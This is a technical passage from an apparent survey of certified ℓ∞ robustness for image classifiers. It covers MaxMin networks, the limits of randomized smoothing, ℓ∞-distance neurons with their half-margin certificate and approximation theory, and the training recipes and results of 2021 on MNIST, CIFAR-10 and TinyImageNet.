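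The theorem doesn't limit the number of layers, and MaxMin often needs many. Anil and colleagues trained networks with a Euclidean constraint to fit a cone of slope 1 in 512 dimensions, where a perfect score is 1.00. With three layers, ReLU scored 0.46, MaxMin 0.72 and full sorting, which sorts the whole layer, 1.00. With seven layers, MaxMin rose to 0.88 and ReLU only to 0.49. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (Cohen, Huster and Cohen, 2019) likewise describes simple functions that full sorting fits easily with two layers but MaxMin needs several layers to fit. But full sorting is harder to train. On MNIST with ℓ∞-constrained weights, its error was 4.88%, compared with 2.28% for MaxMin.

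Preserving the gradient is also not enough. The activation |x| preserves it too, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that no activation acting on single neurons makes such networks expressive under the ℓ∞ constraint.

### MaxMin on MNIST

Anil and colleagues tested ℓ∞ robustness on MNIST using networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. From their charts, Zhang and colleagues took the MaxMin results at ε = 0.3 as 97.0% clean, 34.0% PGD and 2.0% certified accuracy. The exact figures are uncertain, because a table by Anil and colleagues lists 94.7% clean and 22.3% PGD accuracy for their most robust network. The PGD result means that this network's certified accuracy can't be above 22.3%. The same network with ReLU had 83.1% clean and 0.0% PGD accuracy. By 2019, IBP had 91.79% certified accuracy at ε = 0.3.

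The training loss may explain part of this failure. It fell to zero once the margin reached 0.3L, but a certificate at ε = 0.3 requires a margin above 0.6L. (Anil and colleagues give the condition as a margin above Lε/2, apparently a slip.) They effectively trained for a radius of 0.15. Even at ε = 0.1, within that radius, the network's PGD accuracy was only 75.6%, while IBP certified 97.25%.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report that later GroupSort networks also remained well behind interval methods on MNIST. They attribute the gap to the networks' small depth, noting that published MaxMin networks had at most four layers because deeper ones are hard to train. Their own 2022 design, which uses sorted values differently, reaches 93.40% certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

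### Why Euclidean certificates do not carry over

Most work on Lipschitz networks has used the ℓ2 norm, or ordinary Euclidean length. Here a layer is 1-Lipschitz if its weight matrix never lengthens a vector. Orthogonal matrices satisfy this because they only rotate or reflect vectors, and they also preserve the gradient's length. Brau and colleagues describe more than a dozen ways to build such layers, including the one used in the billion-parameter LipNeXt of 2026. They also cite a 2025 theorem that even 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output if they have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

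An ℓ2 certificate implies an ℓ∞ certificate, but a much smaller one. For an image with d values,

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞,

with equality when all values move by the same amount. A certified ℓ2 radius r therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. For CIFAR-10, √d = √3072 is about 55.4, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of

√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

Certified ℓ2 accuracy on CIFAR-10 is usually reported at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, which is smaller than the 0.5 common in tests that use adversarial attacks. A guarantee at this ℓ2 radius implies an ℓ∞ guarantee of only 0.65/255, which is less than one step of the pixel scale and about a twelfth of the standard ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

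A network with a small ℓ2 Lipschitz constant may be more robust in ℓ∞ than this conversion guarantees, but it need not be. For example, a neuron with d inputs and every weight equal to 1/√d is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, but raising every input by ε raises its output by √d · ε. Its ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is therefore √d, which is about 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3072).

### Randomized smoothing

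Randomized smoothing gives a certificate to any classifier, whatever its architecture. One adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and predicts the most frequent class. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a theorem published by Jeremy Cohen's group in 2019 gives the certified ℓ2 radius

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most frequent class and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. On CIFAR-10, this converts to an ℓ∞ radius of about 2.9/255.

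The theorem holds because a perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote can't change much. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is itself a Lipschitz constraint, since Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability is a (1/σ)-Lipschitz function of the image. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so they must be estimated from many noisy copies, for instance 100,000 per image. The certificate therefore holds only with high probability and takes far more computation than a single run.

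More noise gives a larger radius but obscures the image. Certifying 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with the same 90% vote would require σ ≈ 1.36, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that changing the noise distribution does not avoid this problem in general. If a noise distribution guarantees an ℓ∞ radius ε for every possible base classifier, then the expected squared noise in at least 99% of the d coordinates must grow in proportion to ε²d. At a fixed noise level, the radius therefore shrinks like 1/√d.

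A base classifier might look only at the average of all pixel values. Averaging d independent noise values reduces their standard deviation from σ to σ/√d, while shifting every pixel by ε moves the average by the full ε. The classifier can therefore detect the shift unless σ is around ε√d or larger. Correlated noise could hide this one shift with less noise overall, but Blum and colleagues found at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions in which an attacker could shift the image. The noise has to hide the shifts in all of them, and its squared components along these directions add up. Blum and colleagues concluded that certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d is close to the best possible method.

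*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently for each pixel. Greg Yang's group found the same 1/√d limit that year.

These results show that no noise distribution can certify a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every classifier on arbitrarily large images without obscuring the images. They don't show that smoothed classifiers are easy to attack beyond their certified radius, and they don't cover certificates that use additional knowledge about a particular classifier. Because they describe how the required noise grows with d, they may still allow a useful radius at a given image size. For example, for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 and a 90% to 10% vote, the inequality proved by Blum and colleagues requires a typical noise of only 0.034 per pixel, one-fortieth of what Gaussian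 smoothing needs.

Gaussian smoothing does work well at small radii on small images. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43, so σ = 0.34 is enough to certify an image when 90% of its noisy copies receive the same label. Blum and colleagues combined smoothing with adversarial training and reached 62.6% certified accuracy at this radius, compared with 60.5% for COLT in the same year. Mao and colleagues' 2024 benchmark has since reported 64.41%, with proofs that hold with certainty. On a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the same radius and level of agreement would require σ ≈ 2.4.

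## The distance neuron and its one-pass certificate, 2021

Earlier Lipschitz networks kept the weighted sum, and under the ℓ∞ constraint they needed tiny weights. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, dropped the weighted sum altogether. Their neuron stores a vector w and a number b, the bias, and computes

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b = maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

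For example, let w = (0.5, 0.1) and b = 0. The input x = (0.2, 0.7) differs from w by 0.3 in the first coordinate and 0.6 in the second, so the output is 0.6. Training adjusts w and b, which have as many parameters in total as an ordinary neuron with the same inputs. The neuron needs no separate activation function because the absolute value and the maximum make it non-linear. With w = 0 and b = 0, a single neuron with one input computes |x|, which ReLU networks cannot compute under the same constraint.

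An ℓ∞-distance net consists of layers of such neurons. Neuron i in layer l takes the whole output of the previous layer and computes

xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = ‖x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ − w⁽ˡ'ⁱ⁾‖∞ + bᵢ⁽ˡ⁾.

The first layer takes the image as input, and the last layer has one neuron per class, which outputs that class's score. The 2021 CIFAR-10 network had six layers, with 5,120 neurons in each hidden layer and about 121 million parameters in total.

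### Why the network is 1-Lipschitz

The proof needs only the triangle inequality: going from x to w directly is never longer than going by way of a third point x′. So

‖x − w‖∞ ≤ ‖x − x′‖∞ + ‖x′ − w‖∞.

Subtract the last term from both sides, then repeat the argument with x and x′ swapped. The bias cancels, which leaves

|u(x) − u(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖∞.

A single neuron is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, so if a layer's input changes by ε, each neuron's output changes by at most ε. The ℓ∞ norm of the change in the layer's output is the largest of these changes, so it is also at most ε. Stacking layers preserves this property, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz.

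Whether a layer of 1-Lipschitz neurons is itself 1-Lipschitz depends on the norm. A neuron that computes the Euclidean distance to w is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, by the same triangle inequality. But if n such neurons all change by ε, the layer's output moves by √n · ε in the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm avoids this growth because it takes only the largest change among the neurons.

The proof holds for any w and b. A distance neuron subtracts its weights w from the input instead of multiplying by them, so they can be arbitrarily large. Gradient descent can therefore update w and b freely, with no rescaling after each training step to restore the guarantee.

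Distance neurons also avoid the shrinking gradients of ReLU. Unless two coordinates tie for the largest difference, a small change in a neuron's input affects its output through only one coordinate, with slope 1 or −1. That coordinate is the output of a neuron in the previous layer, which also depends on a single coordinate for small changes. For small enough changes, each class score therefore rises or falls one for one with a single pixel value. But the gradient is extremely sparse, so for each image only one entry of each stored vector can receive a training signal. Zhang, Cai and colleagues eased this problem by training with smoother distances first.

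### How errors grow from layer to layer

If every input to a distance neuron lies within ε of a known value, the Lipschitz property guarantees that the output lies within ε of the neuron's output at those known values. For a neuron with w = (0.5, 0.1), input (0.2, 0.7) and ε = 0.1, the output lies in [0.5, 0.7]. Every later layer likewise receives and outputs intervals of half-width at most 0.1.

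An ordinary layer multiplies the half-widths by |W|. If every neuron has two inputs with weights of absolute size 2 and 3, each layer widens the intervals fivefold, and after six layers a half-width of 0.1 has grown to

0.1 × 5⁶ = 1,562.5.

IBP training limits this growth by keeping weights small or zero. A distance net needs no such pressure, whatever vectors it stores.

The interval can even get narrower, since a distance is never negative. If x ranges over [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives the exact range [0, 1] for the single neuron that computes |x|. For the ReLU version of the same function, IBP returned [0, 2].

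Certification depends on the size of the margin relative to the width of the score intervals, so narrow intervals alone are not enough. Large weights in an ordinary network widen the intervals but may also push the scores far apart. A 1-Lipschitz network limits both effects. If two images of different classes lie a distance D apart and the network classifies both correctly, their margins add up to at most 2D. The distance net fixes the interval width in advance, so training only has to enlarge the margin.

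### The margin certificate

With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the general condition for Lipschitz classifiers becomes

ε < margin / 2.

The inequality is strict because two scores could tie at exactly half the margin.

To certify an image, one runs the network once and halves the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. The result is the radius within which the prediction can't change, and computing it doesn't require knowing the correct class, which is unknown in deployment. A single pass therefore shows every ε for which the prediction is certified, whereas IBP takes ε as an input and has to run again for each new value.

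Certifying a distance net is modestly faster than using IBP and much faster than using more elaborate verifiers. In 2022, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues timed certification of the whole CIFAR-10 test set. It took 1.73 seconds for a distance net, 2.74 for IBP, 7.01 for CROWN-IBP, and about 100,000 seconds, or more than a day, for COLT.

The factor of one half comes from the ℓ∞ norm, under which two scores can both move by the full ε. In a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, the vector of score changes has Euclidean length at most ε, so two scores can't both move by that much. The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore the margin divided by √2.

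The certificate had a precedent in nearest-prototype classifiers, which are much simpler. Such a classifier stores one or more vectors, called prototypes, for each class and predicts the class of the prototype nearest the input. In *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020) proved a certified radius of half the difference between the input's distance to the nearest prototype of another class and its distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class. The distance net extends this kind of guarantee from a single comparison of distances to many layers.

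The extra layers improve certified accuracy in practice. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, certified 80.76% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.3 for the 2020 prototype classifier with ℓ∞ distances, while the five-layer distance net of 2021 reached 92.64%.

### What "tight" means

A small example shows how the certified radius can differ from the robust radius. Let each class have one stored vector and the score −‖x − c‖∞, with

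c₁ = (0.2, 0.6), c₂ = (0.9, 0.3) and x = (0.2, 0.7).

This is a distance net with two layers. The first computes the distances d₁ = max(0, 0.1) = 0.1 and d₂ = max(0.7, 0.4) = 0.7. The second turns them into scores with the stored vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) and a bias of −2 for both neurons:

score 1 = max(|0.1 − 2|, |0.7|) − 2 = −0.1

score 2 = max(|0.1|, |0.7 − 2|) − 2 = −0.7.

The network predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.6, so the certified radius is 0.30.

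The robust radius is 0.35, larger than the certified value of 0.30. To change the prediction at 0.30, an attacker would have to increase d₁ and reduce d₂, each by the full size of the perturbation. Reducing d₂ means moving x right, towards c₂. Increasing d₁ by the full amount means moving x up, because x lies directly above c₁. But c₂ lies below x, so moving up also increases the vertical distance to c₂. If x moves up and right by ε, d₁ becomes 0.1 + ε and d₂ is at least 0.4 + ε, so the margin stays at least 0.3 and the prediction remains class 1.

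The attacker does better by moving down and to the right, to (0.2 + ε, 0.7 − ε). Once ε passes 0.05, d₁ equals ε, because the horizontal distance then exceeds the vertical distance, which started at 0.1. The other distance, d₂, is 0.7 − ε. The two are equal at ε = 0.35, at the point (0.55, 0.35), and any further step changes the prediction.

In other cases, the certified radius is exact. Take c₁ = (0, 0), c₂ = (1, 0) and x = (0.1, 0). The distances are 0.1 and 0.9, so the margin is 0.8 and the certified radius is 0.4. Moving x to the right increases its distance from c₁ by as much as it reduces its distance from c₂. After a move of 0.4, x reaches (0.5, 0), halfway between the stored vectors, so the robust radius is also 0.4.

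The abstract by Saralajew and colleagues calls the half-margin a "tight lower bound" on the size of an attack. The bound is tight in the sense that some classifier and image attain it, as the second example shows, so no rule that uses only the margin can guarantee a larger radius. For a particular image, the robust radius may still be much larger than the bound.

Voráček and Hein give an example with a larger gap, in which x is at 0 on a line, the correct stored vector is at 1 and the rival is at 2. The distances are 1 and 2, so the certified radius is 0.5. (They print 1, apparently by mistake.) The boundary is at 1.5, so the robust radius is 1.5, three times the certified radius. If the rival moves to 1.01, the certified radius drops to 0.005 while the robust radius is still 1.005. The margin is small because both stored vectors are far away in the same direction, and the attacker has to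 pass the correct one before gaining anything.

For two stored vectors that differ in every coordinate, Voráček and Hein derived the exact ℓ∞ radius of a correctly classified image. Let sᵢ be the sign of the i-th entry of c₂ − c₁. Then

R = ½ · ( maxᵢ sᵢ(c₂ − x)ᵢ − maxᵢ sᵢ(x − c₁)ᵢ ).

The half-margin has the same form, but with absolute values instead of signed differences. In the first example, s = (1, −1). The first maximum is 0.7, equal to the distance. The second is the larger of 0 and −0.1, which is 0, whereas the distance is 0.1, so R = 0.35. The certificate is exact when x's largest deviation from each vector lies in the direction from c₁ to c₂.

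This formula doesn't extend to realistic networks. Voráček and Hein proved that computing the exact ℓ∞ radius is NP-hard if a class can have several stored vectors and pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Their proof again encodes 3-SAT. The wrong class has the single vector (0, …, 0, 3), which is at least 2 away from every allowed image because the last coordinate can't exceed 1. Each clause becomes a stored vector of the correct class, with −1 for each unnegated variable in the clause, 2 for each negated variable and 0 elsewhere. An image is at most 2 away from such a vector, and exactly 2 away only if it satisfies the clause. The wrong class can therefore be as close as the correct class only at an image that satisfies every clause.

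A two-layer distance net can compute the scores of such a classifier exactly, so finding the exact radius of a distance net is NP-hard, as it is for ReLU networks. The advantage of distance nets is a lower bound on the radius that takes almost no computation and that training can make large.

In practice, the bound is often close. For a prototype classifier on MNIST, Voráček and Hein measured an average half-margin of 0.3545. Their pairwise formula raised the average to 0.3560, and restricting pixels to the range from 0 to 1 raised it to 0.3616, about 2% above the half-margin. For deep distance nets, accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the accuracy any verifier could certify. In the 2022 comparison, the original CIFAR-10 network had 36.19% PGD accuracy and 33.30% certified accuracy at 8/255, so a perfect verifier could have added at most 2.89 points. With the improved training of late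 2021, the gap was 1.78 points.

### Which functions a distance net can represent

Zhang, Cai and colleagues also proved a universal approximation theorem. For any single-output 1-Lipschitz function f on a bounded region and any error η > 0, there is a distance net that stays within η of f everywhere in the region. The net needs at most d + 2 neurons per layer, where d is the number of inputs.

The proof builds f out of pyramids. Choose points z₁, …, z_N so that every x in the region is within η/2 of at least one of them. For each point, define

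pᵢ(x) = f(zᵢ) − ‖x − zᵢ‖∞.

With two inputs, the graph of pᵢ is a pyramid with a square base and its peak at height f(zᵢ). No pyramid rises above f, because f can fall by at most ‖x − zᵢ‖∞ between zᵢ and x. At every x, some pyramid also comes within η of f. If zᵢ is within η/2 of x, then f(zᵢ) ≥ f(x) − η/2, and the pyramid falls by at most another η/2 between zᵢ and x, so pᵢ(x) ≥ f(x) − η. The maximum of all the pyramids therefore lies between f(x) − η and f(x).

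The approximation is jagged even when the target function is flat. For f = 0 on [0, 1] with peaks every 0.1, the maximum of the pyramids is a sawtooth that dips to −0.05 between peaks. Its slope is 1 or −1 almost everywhere, as it must be for every distance net with a single input.

Distance neurons can compute the maximum of the pyramids using three elementary operations, each of which one neuron can perform. Let C be at least twice the largest absolute value any input can take.

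| Operation | Result | Stored vector | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projection | xⱼ | −C in place j, 0 elsewhere | −C |
| Negation | −xⱼ | C in place j, 0 elsewhere | −C |
| Maximum | max(xⱼ, xₖ) | −C in places j and k, 0 elsewhere | −C |

The large stored value makes the chosen coordinate's term the largest, and the bias then cancels the offset this value adds. With inputs between −1 and 1 and C = 2, projecting (0.3, −0.8) onto its first coordinate gives max(|0.3 + 2|, |−0.8|) − 2 = 0.3. The negation neuron produced the scores in the two-class example.

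Each layer has d neurons that copy the image forward by projection, one that works on the current pyramid, and one that keeps the highest pyramid value so far. This accounts for the width of d + 2. A single distance neuron can't compute the pyramid directly, because it would also react to the two extra neurons in the layer before. But three layers per pyramid are enough, with the stored values shifted to add or subtract constants:

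1. Compute the largest of the differences xⱼ − zⱼ.
2. Take the maximum of that result and all the differences zⱼ − xⱼ, which gives ‖x − z‖∞.
3. Subtract this distance from f(z), compare the result with the highest value so far and keep the larger one.

For CIFAR-10, the network would be only 3,074 neurons wide but far too deep to build. Each point covers a cube with side η, so the construction needs about (1/η)ᵈ pyramids to cover all images with values between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1 and d = 3,072, that is 10³⁰⁷² pyramids and three times as many layers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, note this exponential growth and add that the theorem isn't directly helpful for certified classification, where the network only has to separate the classes. For this, they prove that one hidden neuron per training image is enough.

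The theorem rules out the kind of failure that Huster and colleagues found in ReLU networks, since distance-based networks can in principle approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. But it is weak evidence about performance, because Anil and colleagues had proved a similar theorem for MaxMin networks, which then certified almost nothing on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

### The generalization bound

A network with wide margins on its training images may have narrow ones on new images. Zhang, Cai and colleagues bounded this risk for binary classification, with labels y = ±1 and a score g(x) whose sign is the prediction. A perturbation of size r can lower y · g(x) by at most r, so every image with y · g(x) > r is still classified correctly after any such perturbation.

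Consider distance nets with depth L and width W, and n training images drawn at random. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2t²), every such network satisfies, for all δ between 0 and 1,

robust error at radius r ≤ S(r + δ) + Õ( L·W² / (δ√n) ) + √( log log₂(2/δ) / n ) + t/√n.

The left side is the probability that a new image is misclassified or has an adversarial example within r. S(r + δ) is the share of training images whose margin, y · g(x), is at most r + δ. Õ hides constant and logarithmic factors. A larger δ shrinks the second term but increases S(r + δ). If a small network had wide margins on enough training images, the bound would guarantee that it is robust on new ones.

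Networks of practical size are nowhere near this regime. With W = 5,120, L = 6 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the second term is on the order of

6 × 5,120² / √50,000 ≈ 703,000

even at δ = 1, the most favourable value. At δ = 8/255 it is about 22 million. An error rate is never above 1, so the bound excludes nothing unless the hidden constant is smaller than about one in 700,000. To bring the term down to 1 at δ = 1 without help from that constant, one would need about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ training images.

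A sharper proof would have to greatly improve the dependence on network size. Replacing L·W² by its square root, roughly what one might hope for from counting parameters, still gives about 56. So the theorem can't explain why distance nets of this size perform as they do on new images, and their certified accuracy has to be measured on a test set. The certificate for an individual image doesn't depend on the theorem or the test set, because the 1-Lipschitz property holds for every input, including those unlike the training data.

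## Training with sparse gradients and the first results, 2021

Training a distance net only has to widen its margins, but gradient descent barely does this without special measures. When Zhang, Cai and colleagues left out three of the measures they used, their CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 7.02% at ε = 8/255, compared with 33.30% when they used them all. The lower figure is below the 10% that a classifier would get by giving every image the same label, since no perturbation changes its output.

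### Why plain training fails

In a distance neuron, only the weight at the coordinate where the input and weights differ most receives a gradient. For w = (0.5, 0.1) and the input (0.2, 0.7), a small increase in the 0.1 lowers the output by the same amount, but a small change in the 0.5 has no effect. In a weighted sum of the same inputs, changing either weight would change the output.

Stacking layers makes this much worse. A class score passes its gradient to one weight and to one neuron in the layer below. That neuron again passes it to one weight and one neuron, and so on down to a single pixel value. In a network with six layers, each score therefore reaches six weights. The loss for this network depends on two scores, those of the correct class and its strongest rival, so each image trains at most 12 of the 121 million parameters, not counting biases and ignoring normalization. An epoch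 has 50,000 images, which together reach at most

12 × 50,000 = 600,000 weights,

or about 0.5% of the total. This agrees with what Zhang, Cai and colleagues observed in practice: fewer than 1% of the parameters changed in an epoch.

Other networks built on maxima have the same problem. *Exploiting Subgradient Sparsity in Max-Plus Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose last layer adds a weight to each input and takes the largest sum. Its method keeps the sparse gradients and trains at each step on the example with the highest loss, aiming to push that loss below log 2. A cross-entropy loss below log 2 means that the correct class has a probability above one half, so when the highest loss is below log 2, the network classifies the whole training set correctly.

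### A smooth distance that gradually sharpens

For distance nets, the main remedy is the ℓp relaxation. During training, each neuron computes

‖x − w‖ₚ + b = ( Σᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ|ᵖ )^(1/p) + b

instead of the ℓ∞ distance. With p = 2 this is the ordinary Euclidean distance, to which every coordinate contributes. As p grows, the largest difference increasingly dominates the sum, and in the limit only the largest one counts. The gradient for weight i has the size

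( |xᵢ − wᵢ| / ‖x − w‖ₚ )^(p−1),

which is above zero for every coordinate where x and w differ. The following table gives the gradient of a weight as a fraction of the gradient at the coordinate with the largest difference.

| p | Difference half the largest | 95% of the largest | 99.9% of the largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.006 | 0.91 |
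| 1000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 8, any coordinate whose difference is close to the largest gets a useful gradient, and a neuron with 5,120 inputs may have many such coordinates. At p = 1000, the difference has to be within a fraction of a percent of the largest for the coordinate to get a useful gradient.

During training, p rises from 8 to 1000 and is then set to infinity for the last epochs. In *L inf dist net v2*, the group's later code release, the command for reproducing the 2021 CIFAR-10 result holds p at 8 for 100 epochs, raises it until epoch 750, and trains the last 50 epochs with the true ℓ∞ distance. If p grows exponentially, it doubles about every 93 epochs.

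The final jump from p = 1000 to infinity changes the distances only slightly. For a neuron with n inputs, the ℓp distance is at most n^(1/p) times the ℓ∞ distance. With n = 5,120, this factor is 2.9 at p = 8, but only 1.009 at p = 1000. The jump is still necessary because the half-margin certificate requires neurons to be 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, and they aren't when p is finite.

### Subtracting the mean without rescaling

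Distances are never negative, so without a correction the outputs of a distance layer are not centered on zero and can drift from layer to layer. Ordinary networks usually control such drift with batch normalization, but it divides by each neuron's standard deviation, which would invalidate the certificate. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, multiplies every change in a neuron's output by 10, and five hidden layers of this kind could multiply a perturbation by 100,000.

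Zhang, Cai and colleagues therefore kept only the subtraction of the mean, which they call mean shift normalization. Subtracting a constant does not affect how fast a function changes. During training, the mean comes from the current batch. Afterwards, the network uses a fixed mean, which acts as part of the bias, so the finished network is still an ordinary distance net.

### Layers that start as copies

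A deep network should be able to do at least as well as a shallower one, since its extra layers could copy their input. But gradient descent from random initial weights often fails to find such a solution. Ordinary networks usually address this with skip connections. In a distance net, a skip connection would double the guaranteed limit on the rate of change, because x + g(x) can change by 2ε when x changes by ε.

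Instead, the 2021 recipe initializes the layers to copy their input. In a layer with as many outputs as inputs, neuron j gets the weight −10 at coordinate j and small random weights elsewhere. As long as the inputs are also small, the neuron outputs xⱼ + 10, like the projection neuron in the universal approximation proof. Mean shift then subtracts the 10 and the average of xⱼ.

The copying works almost as well under the ℓp relaxation. If the other 5,119 differences all have size 1, they contribute 5,119 to the sum at p = 8, while the diagonal term contributes 10⁸. The gradient can therefore flow from the scores back to the image from the first step. Training can change the −10 like any other weight, so the layers can stop copying.

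### Weight decay in the matching norm

Weight decay is a common precaution against overfitting that shrinks all weights a little at every step, which is equivalent to penalizing the squared Euclidean length of the weight vector. It suits a weighted sum, in which every weight contributes to the output, but is poorly suited to a distance neuron. If a weight receives no gradient from the data, only weight decay changes it, so it drifts towards zero whether or not that helps.

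The recipe penalizes the ℓp norm of the weights instead, with the same p as the neurons. For a penalty on ‖w‖ₚ², the pull on weight i is proportional to

wᵢ · ( |wᵢ| / ‖w‖ₚ )^(p−2).

With p = 2 the second factor is 1, which gives ordinary weight decay. With p = 8, a weight half as large as ‖w‖ₚ shrinks at 1/64 of the ordinary rate. As p rises, the penalty increasingly acts only on the largest weights, which are also the most likely to determine a neuron's output.

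### What the ablation covers

The jump from 7.02% to 33.30% comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to measure their contribution. The ablation covers the ℓp relaxation, the copying layers and the ℓp weight decay, but Zhang, Cai and colleagues did not test the network without mean shift, so the contribution of mean shift is unknown. The weight decay is probably not essential, since Zhang, Jiang and colleagues left it out later in 2021 and got a higher certified accuracy with the same architecture and a new loss.

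The 2021 recipe trained the plain distance net with the hinge loss, which penalizes each image by the amount its margin falls short of a target. A certificate at 8/255 needs a margin just above 16/255, but the recipe set the target at 80/255. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced the flaw behind this odd choice to the ℓp relaxation, which greatly raises the network's Lipschitz constant in early training.

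### A small ordinary network on top

Zhang, Cai and colleagues got their best results from a hybrid in which a distance net turns the image into a list of features and a small ordinary network computes the class scores from them. In the released settings, the ordinary network has one hidden layer with 512 neurons.

The half-margin rule doesn't apply to the hybrid, because the top network isn't 1-Lipschitz. Its certificate combines the Lipschitz property with interval bounds:

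1. Run the distance layers on the image to get the features.
2. No feature can change by more than ε, so all possible features lie in a box of half-width ε around the computed values.
3. Feed this box into IBP, just as one would feed in the box around an image, and push it through the top network.
4. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, the image has a certificate.

Only the two layers of the top network can widen the intervals, whereas in an ordinary network every layer can.

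The top network can probably make better use of the features, because a weighted sum can add up weak evidence from hundreds of coordinates, while a distance neuron reacts to one at a time. But the hybrid is less simple than the plain distance net. It trains on worst-case scores from IBP, so it needs a schedule for ε as well as one for p. The released settings raise ε over the first 100 epochs to 8.8/255, slightly above the test radius. Like IBP, the hybrid needs a separate run to certify each ε.

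On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the top network raised certified accuracy from 33.30% to 35.42% but lowered clean accuracy from 56.80% to 50.80%. PGD accuracy hardly changed (37.46% to 37.06%), which suggests that the hybrid was no more robust than the plain distance net and that the gain came from proving more of the robustness that was already there. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the top network raised certified accuracy from 92.64% to 93.09%.

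### How the results compared

These are certified accuracies from 2021 and the best CROWN-IBP results from the two years before.

| Test | Distance net | Hybrid | CROWN-IBP | IBP (Shi and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 92.64% | 93.09% | 92.98% | 93.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 33.30% | 35.42% | 33.38% | 34.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 19.28% | – | 23.20% | 24.48% |
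| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | – | 16.31% | 15.86% | 17.64% |

The hybrid beat the earlier interval methods on all three tests where both have results, but Shi and colleagues, working at the same time, improved plain IBP enough to match it on MNIST and overtake it on TinyImageNet. The hybrid still led by 0.45 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a margin close to the noise. Shi and colleagues list the distance network at 35.10% in their comparison, presumably from an earlier version of the paper.

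The plain distance net's lead also depends on the baseline. It is 4.11 points over the 29.19% from the rerun of IBP, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues used for comparison, but only 1.26 points over the 32.04% that an exact verifier proved for the best network of Gowal and colleagues.

At other radii, the 2021 recipe did worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran the original code on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and got 50.94%, about three points below CROWN-IBP and almost ten below COLT. At 16/255, the plain distance net also scored below every interval method in the table. They described the 2021 performance as only comparable to that of ordinary networks, and said the need for an ordinary network on top cast doubt on whether distance nets were the better design.

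The 2021 networks were very simple. Every neuron in a hidden layer takes input from the whole previous layer, so the architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. On TinyImageNet, the hybrid reached 16.31%, compared with 15.86% for a WideResNet, a large network with convolutions, which detect the same local pattern all over an image. The WideResNet used 33 times as much computation.

All these figures are now out of date. The plain distance net reached 40.06% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 later in 2021, and the TinyImageNet record passed 20% in 2023. But the early advantage at 8/255 has lasted. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, a 2026 paper on training ordinary networks, omits this test from one of its comparisons because Lipschitz-based methods have been the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there.

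### Training time

Zhang, Cai and colleagues measured training times per CIFAR-10 epoch of 19.7 seconds for the distance net, 17.4 for IBP and 112.4 for CROWN-IBP. The distance net needed 800 epochs, compared with 3,200 in the published IBP schedule, so at these speeds training takes about 4.4 hours for the distance net and 15.5 hours for IBP.

The long schedule was hard to shorten. When Shi and colleagues cut the distance net's training to 160 epochs, shrinking every phase in proportion, certified accuracy was 31.56%. Their own version of IBP reached 34.97% in the same number of epochs. This was one attempt by a rival group, which didn't report retuning the other settings, so a better short schedule may exist. But a slow rise in p seems to matter for distance nets the way a slow rise in ε matters for IBP.

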